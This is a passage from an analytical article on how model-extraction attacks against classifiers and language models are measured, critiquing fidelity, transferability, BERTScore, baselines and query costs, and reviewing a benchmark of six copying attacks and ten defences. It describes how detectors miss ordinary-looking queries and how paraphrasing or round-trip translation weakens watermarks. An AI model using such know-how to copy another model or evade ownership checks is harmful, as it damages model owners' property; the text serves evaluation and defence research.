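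Liang and colleagues define fidelity as the copy's task score divided by the target's. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, their best copy scored 78.5% and the target 82.8%, which gives a fidelity of 95%. PIQA questions have two options, so with these scores the two models could have given the same answer to anywhere from 61% to 96% of the questions. Krishna and colleagues' BERT copy also had a fidelity of 95% on film reviews, but they measured the percentage of its answers that matched the target's.

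### Transferability

A third common measure is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made with the copy that also fool the target. If x is an input and x′ is a slightly altered version that changes the copy's answer, then:

```
transferability = Pr [ argmax T(x′) ≠ argmax T(x) ],   for x′ with argmax C(x′) ≠ argmax C(x)
```

It tests whether the two models draw the line between classes in similar places.

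The result depends heavily on how much the attacker may alter the input. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk et al., 2025) compared 12 papers on image classifiers that reported transferability. The largest change these papers allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, on a scale where pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A change of 0.90 can fool almost any classifier, even if the attacker's copy is poor, so Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that these scores can't be used to compare attacks.

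Text has no such scale. Xuanli He and colleagues put typing errors in the words that most affected their BERT copies' predictions, while other attackers swap whole words. A fair comparison would use the same kind and number of changes for every attack. It would also test the same number of random changes, to show how often the target model fails when no copy is used to choose them.

### What BERTScore measures and misses

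Counting identical answers doesn't work for generated text, because two long answers almost never match word for word. A common substitute is BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. A pretrained model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context. For each token in the copy's answer, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the target's answer, then averages these similarities to get precision. Matching in the other direction gives recall, and the two combine into an F1 score.

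Raw scores are misleadingly high because even unrelated English sentences have many similar tokens. In Liang and colleagues' Czech test, an untrained Llama3-8B scored 0.868 against human translations, although its BLEU score was only 10.5 out of 100. The target scored 0.957. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling:

```
rescaled score = (F1 − b) / (1 − b)
```

Here b is the average score of unrelated sentences, about 0.83 for the large English RoBERTa model that BERTScore normally uses. If Liang and colleagues used that model, rescaling changes their two scores to about 0.22 and 0.75, a much clearer difference. Unrelated texts score about zero after rescaling, and some pairs fall below zero.

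Rescaling doesn't help with errors of fact. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" differ in one token and would get a high score. A copy that answers only "809" when the target writes a page of working and then "809" would score low, even though the final answers match. RoBERTa also accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so unless a researcher splits long answers, the score ignores everything past that limit, often including the conclusion.

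For questions with a definite answer, a researcher can extract and compare the models' final answers, including the wrong ones. A shared wrong answer, such as 412 when the correct answer is 809, is better evidence of a connection than a shared correct answer. For open-ended text, it helps to measure how closely two sets of the target's own answers match. Gudibande and colleagues did this with ChatGPT, which gave them a realistic upper limit for the copies.

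### How much the student could do already

Attackers on language models start from a pretrained model, here called the untouched student, which can already do much of what the target does. Suppose the target scores 80 on a test, the untouched student 55 and the finished copy 60. The copy has 75% of the target's score, which sounds like a serious leak. But most of that was there before the attacker sent a single query, and the copy has closed only a fifth of the gap:

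```
share of the gap closed = (copy − untouched student) / (target − untouched student)
                        = (60 − 55) / (80 − 55)  =  20%
```

Liang and colleagues did publish the untouched student's scores, so the calculation is possible for their copies.

| Test and method | Target | Untouched student | Copy | Share of target's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, LoRD | 82.8 | 62.2 | 78.5 | 95% | 79% |
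| PIQA, plain imitation | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 92% | 67% |
| Czech to English, LoRD | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.9 | 80% | 69% |
| TruthfulQA, LoRD | 41.4 | 39.1 | 40.8 | 99% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA, plain imitation | 41.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 92% | −43% |

The copies closed most of the gap on PIQA and translation. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the target was only 2.3 points ahead to begin with. Results there varied between training runs by about 5 points for LoRD and about 17 for plain imitation, so the last two percentages are not meaningful. The gap calculation is useful only if the gap is clearly larger than this variation.

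It also credits the target with every improvement from training on its answers, even improvements that any answers would have brought. Training on sixty-four examples stopped Liang and colleagues' copy from surrounding its database queries with other text, and human-written examples might have done the same. To separate these effects, a researcher can train the same student on the same questions with answers from people, another model or the student itself. Kim and colleagues tried the student's own solutions in their study of reasoning and found that the target's helped far more.

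### Why so few attacks are comparable

Oliynyk and colleagues' 2025 paper is the most thorough attempt to work out which attacks can be compared. Of the 97 papers they reviewed, they sorted the 47 on image classifiers by what the attacker knows.

| Attacker's knowledge | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Data | the target's own kind; related data; unrelated data; no real data |
| Answers | labels; probabilities; explanations or gradients |
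| Target's architecture | same as the copy's; different |

This makes 4 × 3 × 2, or 24, settings. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same setting, since an attacker with the target's kind of data and full probabilities has a much easier job than one with unrelated pictures and only labels. A quarter of the settings had no papers, and more than half had at most three. The most popular setting, with unrelated data, labels only and a different architecture, had at most 11.

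Papers in the same setting may still be hard to compare. None of the three measures (accuracy, fidelity and transferability) appeared in all 47 papers. Few papers explicitly stated a threat model, and some stated one but tested another. Forty-five used at least one of three small-image datasets (CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST). Oliynyk and colleagues warn that attacks that work on the simplest of these often do worse on harder datasets.

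Most papers (29) also didn't report whether the copy started from pretrained weights, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to leave this factor out of their classification. For text models, pretraining is probably the most important factor. Including it would double the number of settings to 48, and other forms of answer, such as generated text or a reasoning trace, would add more.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that, before the experiments, researchers state what the attacker knows, including any pretrained models, and how many queries the attacker may send. This limit should include any queries used to check the copy during training. The main comparisons should be with earlier attacks that make the same assumptions. Researchers should report accuracy and fidelity together, along with the target's own accuracy, and leave standard test sets whole. They should also remove each new component of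 an attack in turn to check that it helps. After the main experiments, they should test the attack against defences and live services, publish their code, and report attacks that failed.

Oliynyk and colleagues think this advice applies to every kind of model, but they are more cautious about the evidence. They call the work outside image classification "rather scattered" and too undeveloped for general conclusions about how to evaluate attacks. A year later, *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying a language model's skill at judging answers, still described the attacks on large language models as few. There are more now, but Oliynyk and colleagues' caution still seems right, because the attacks on generated text described earlier used anything from 16 queries to several million, and their measures included BLEU, exact matches, exam scores and grades from another model.

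### Queries, tokens and dollars

The number of queries is the usual measure of an attack's cost. It works fairly well for classifiers, but for language models it can hide enormous differences. A thousand one-token labels total 1,000 tokens, a thousand 1,500-token answers total 1.5 million, and a thousand 10,000-token reasoning traces total 10 million. At $15 per million tokens, ignoring the cost of the questions, the attacker would pay 1.5 cents, $22.50 and $150 respectively.

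Comparisons also depend on which queries a researcher counts. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, sent about 59 questions for every trace they trained on. Oliynyk and colleagues also distinguish the query budget, a limit set from outside, from the number of queries an attack needs before the copy stops improving. Many papers report only the budget, so their attacks may appear to need more queries than they do.

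Dividing the number of queries by the size of the target's training set helps put it in context. In Oliynyk and colleagues' collection, most attacks on image classifiers used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while those without real data used at least 100. This ratio makes little sense for a language model trained on trillions of tokens by a company that doesn't publish the size of the training set.

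Costs in dollars are easier to interpret, if it is clear what the money bought. Mindgard, an AI security company, compares the $50 that Birch and colleagues spent to the price of a nice dinner, but that sum covered only ChatGPT's answers, not training the copies or the researchers' time. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the cost of building the target model without copying, which is needed for comparison, is also usually unknown.

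### Overlap with the test

A copy can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. Public test questions circulate on the web, so the pretraining data of both the target and the student may have included them before any copying began. If so, high scores and close agreement partly result from this shared data. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend checking the attacker's data for overlap with the target's training and test data, and they list how much overlap occurs in practice as an open question. For text models, outsiders usually can't check, because companies rarely publish their pretraining data.

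The untouched student's score is a partial remedy, because it already reflects anything the student memorised beforehand. Tests written after both models were trained are better. Neither remedy helps if the attacker's queries resemble the test, which is common when researchers take their queries from the training half of a data set and test on the other half. The copy then practises the exact format of the test, and an attacker who wants it for other uses would not value that practice.

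### Testing on live services

Attacks on commercial services are the most realistic tests but the hardest to repeat, because the owner can change the model at any time without saying so. Researchers often don't know the target's architecture or training data, and may be unable to measure its accuracy on its original task. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* retested commercial machine-learning services and found that many of its results contradicted earlier reports. It also traced how the vulnerability of the same services had changed, using data from the previous four years. Reports of success rates on a live service therefore need to include the date of the test and, where possible, the model version.

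Copying a model also raises an ethical problem because, as Oliynyk and colleagues note, it may damage the owner's intellectual property even when done for science. They still recommend tests on real services, since defenders need to know which attacks work in practice, but ask for a fixed set-up and responsible disclosure. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission first, and Liang and colleagues sent their paper to the companies whose models they had copied. Researchers can instead attack open models that stand in for commercial ones, since anyone can download the open models and test them again years later.

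### Six attacks with the same budget

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, from October 2026, took that approach. It tested six attacks, ten defences and two ways for an attacker to adapt, all on open models with a standard budget of 1,000 queries. Yushun Dong, a co-author, also co-wrote two of the methods it tested, the QEDKS attack and the MMD detector.

The comparison of attacks used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target, and every copy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the attacks used the same 1,000 questions, Model Leeching put questions from the same pool into its own template, and QEDKS generated its own questions. Four-fifths of the pool came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from 11 public sets of questions.

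The researchers measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests. They measured fidelity by giving the copy and the target 3,000 other prompts and comparing the answers using rescaled BERTScore. They also measured repetition, the share of an answer's four-token sequences that had appeared earlier in the same answer. The table shows two of the six tests and the averages.

| Attack | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (word problems) | Average of six tests | Fidelity | Repetition |
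|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58.6 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 0.337 | 0.12 |
| Model Leeching | 63.4 | 77.5 | 61.1 | 0.073 | 0.06 |
| LoRD | 46.4 | 84.5 | 57.4 | 0.289 | 0.19 |
| SODA | 58.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 0.338 | 0.12 |
| GAD | 35.1 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 0.148 | 0.56 |
| QEDKS | 58.5 | 84.1 | 59.1 | 0.349 | 0.12 |

No attack did best on everything. Model Leeching shows most clearly why a study needs to measure both accuracy and fidelity, since its copy tied for the best average accuracy but had the lowest fidelity. The copy had trained only on short answers cut from the target's replies, so it gave correct answers that looked nothing like the target's. LoRD and GAD, the two attacks that train on the copy's latest attempts, did worse on average than plain imitation. GAD scored best on word problems, but on MMLU it barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. More than half of the four-token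 sequences in its answers were repeats.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. The first, second and fourth copies are within 0.1 points of each other on average accuracy, but the limited number of test questions alone leaves an uncertainty of about half a point. The researchers don't report repeated training runs. In another experiment with the same stated models and budget, the baseline copy, also made by plain imitation, averaged 58.3 instead of 61.1. This unexplained 2.8-point difference is larger than most of the differences between attacks.

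The amount of training also differed between methods with equal budgets. Plain imitation used its 1,000 answers once, in batches of 32, which gave about 31 updates to the copy's weights. QEDKS and Model Leeching used theirs twice, in batches of 16, which gave about 125 updates, with a learning rate (the size of each step) ten times as high. The researchers deliberately kept each method's own procedure, which is reasonable, but it means the table compares whole methods and can't show whether a better result came from the questions, the loss or more training.

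### Ten defences with uneven results

To test the defences, the researchers switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, as the student. Three defences altered the target's answers to make them less useful. Each pair of figures gives the copy's average accuracy and its fidelity.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
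|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.6 / −0.02 | 56.8 / −0.04 | 56.6 / −0.04 | 57.3 / −0.02 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 / 0.14 | 59.8 / −0.07 | 63.8 / 0.18 | 62.6 / 0.09 |
| SODA | 57.7 / 0.04 | 58.3 / 0.04 | 57.5 / 0.04 | 57.1 / 0.04 |

Antidistillation sampling made the QEDKS copy clearly worse but barely affected the copies made by plain imitation and SODA. DOGe made the QEDKS copy slightly better. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on how each attack uses the answers. A simpler explanation is that there was little for a defence to prevent with plain imitation and SODA. Even without a defence (first column), their copies resembled the target hardly more than unrelated text would.

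The three methods of marking answers did no better. The test for antidistillation fingerprinting found no signal in two of the three copies trained on marked answers, and a negligible one in the third. GINSEW's signals were all below 10⁻¹⁹, so small that differences between them are probably meaningless.

The third method, the "radioactive" watermark, gave a more worrying result. The test put the odds of such a strong signal arising by chance at about one in 39 million for the QEDKS copy trained on marked answers, and about one in 38 million for the QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers. The test's assumptions must have failed somehow. An owner who tested only a suspect model, without an unmarked control, could have mistaken such a result for overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

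The MMD and SEAT detectors each caught all 20 batches of 50 QEDKS queries, which have distinctive templates and follow-ups. Against plain imitation, whose queries were mostly real users' requests, MMD caught no batches and SEAT caught one. PRADA caught one batch from plain imitation and none from QEDKS. The false-alarm rates were 0% for MMD and SEAT and 25% for PRADA, but they were measured on only four honest batches. A detector that flagged 40% of honest batches would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of the four.

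The tenth defence, DuFFin, is meant to identify a copy after training. It gives a suspect model 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often the answers match the target's. It ranked a copy above an independent model in only 2 of 12 pairings, while random guessing would average 6.

The two adaptive attacks rewrote marked answers before training on them, one by paraphrasing and the other by translating them into French and back. Both used the Llama models again, with plain imitation. Paraphrasing lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points and its fidelity by more than half. Translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points and removed nearly all the fidelity in two of the three cases. Both attacks weakened the radioactive signal, but the test had not detected that signal even without rewriting (an unrelated model would match it 31% of the time). The experiment therefore shows that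 rewriting damages the copy, but it can't show whether rewriting would defeat a working watermark.

### What larger budgets did

The researchers repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. Each pair of figures again gives average accuracy and fidelity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60.7 / 0.343 | 61.1 / 0.337 | 60.5 / 0.139 |
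| Model Leeching | 61.7 / 0.337 | 61.1 / 0.073 | 56.3 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 / 0.350 | 59.1 / 0.349 | 57.7 / 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.9 / 0.344 | 61.1 / 0.338 | 61.4 / 0.159 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy by at most half a point and did not improve fidelity. The researchers conclude that the effect of the number of queries depends on how an attack gets its questions and trains on the answers. That explains why, in Model Leeching, more training on short answers moved the copy further from the target's style. It doesn't explain plain imitation, because a copy that trains on 10,000 of the target's complete answers should write more like the target, not less.

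The most likely cause is a fault in the training. Repetition in the plain-imitation copy rose from 0.12 to 0.46 at the largest budget, as expected if the copy had not learned when to stop. If so, these results are weak evidence that attackers gain nothing from more queries. DeepSeek's smaller models improved greatly with 800,000 samples from R1.

### The missing baseline

The benchmark doesn't report the accuracy of the target or the untouched student, or the untouched student's fidelity by BERTScore, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between the student and the target any of the six attacks closed.

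Plain imitation on 100 answers makes only three or four small updates to the weights, so that copy must be almost identical to the model it started from. In the budget table, the other three attacks score close to it at 100 queries, with accuracies between 59.9 and 61.7 and fidelities between 0.337 and 0.350. The untouched Llama student therefore probably scores about 61% with a fidelity of about 0.34, the same as the best copies at 1,000 queries. Meta made both Llama models, which would explain why they resembled each other before the attack. If so, LoRD and GAD made their students worse, and the capability ranking mostly reflects how little each attack harmed its student.

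Published scores for the same student can't settle the question because they depend too much on how the test is run. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) measured the student at 72.5% on HellaSwag (a test of everyday common sense), 63.5% on MMLU and 77.6% on GSM8K. The Model Leeching copy scored 72.2%, 63.4% and 77.5%, so by this comparison it had learned nothing. Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists the student at 84.5% on GSM8K when the prompt includes eight worked examples, and an earlier 70B model, close to the target, at 95.1%. Plain imitation closed 3% of the gap on GSM8K if we use Meta's figure for the student, and 41% if we use Kurt's.

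The benchmark does include one direct measurement of a student before training, in the DuFFin test. That student, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the Qwen target on 27.8% of the questions. It agreed on 25.2% after plain imitation and 25.4% after SODA, but these drops are small enough to be chance. After QEDKS it agreed on 46.7%, which closes about a quarter of the gap to full agreement. The researchers' control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, agreed on 70.5%. Without sending a query, an attacker could have downloaded that model and got closer to the target than any of the copies did.

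The meaning of the defence results also depends on the baseline, which is the untouched Qwen student's accuracy. Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%. If the untouched student scores about 57.6%, as the barely changed copy from plain imitation suggests, QEDKS had gained 5.7 points and the defence removed about 60% of that gain. If the untouched student scores 62%, the defence left the attacker with a worse model than they started with. Running the six tests on the original student would show its actual score, without querying the target model or training anything.
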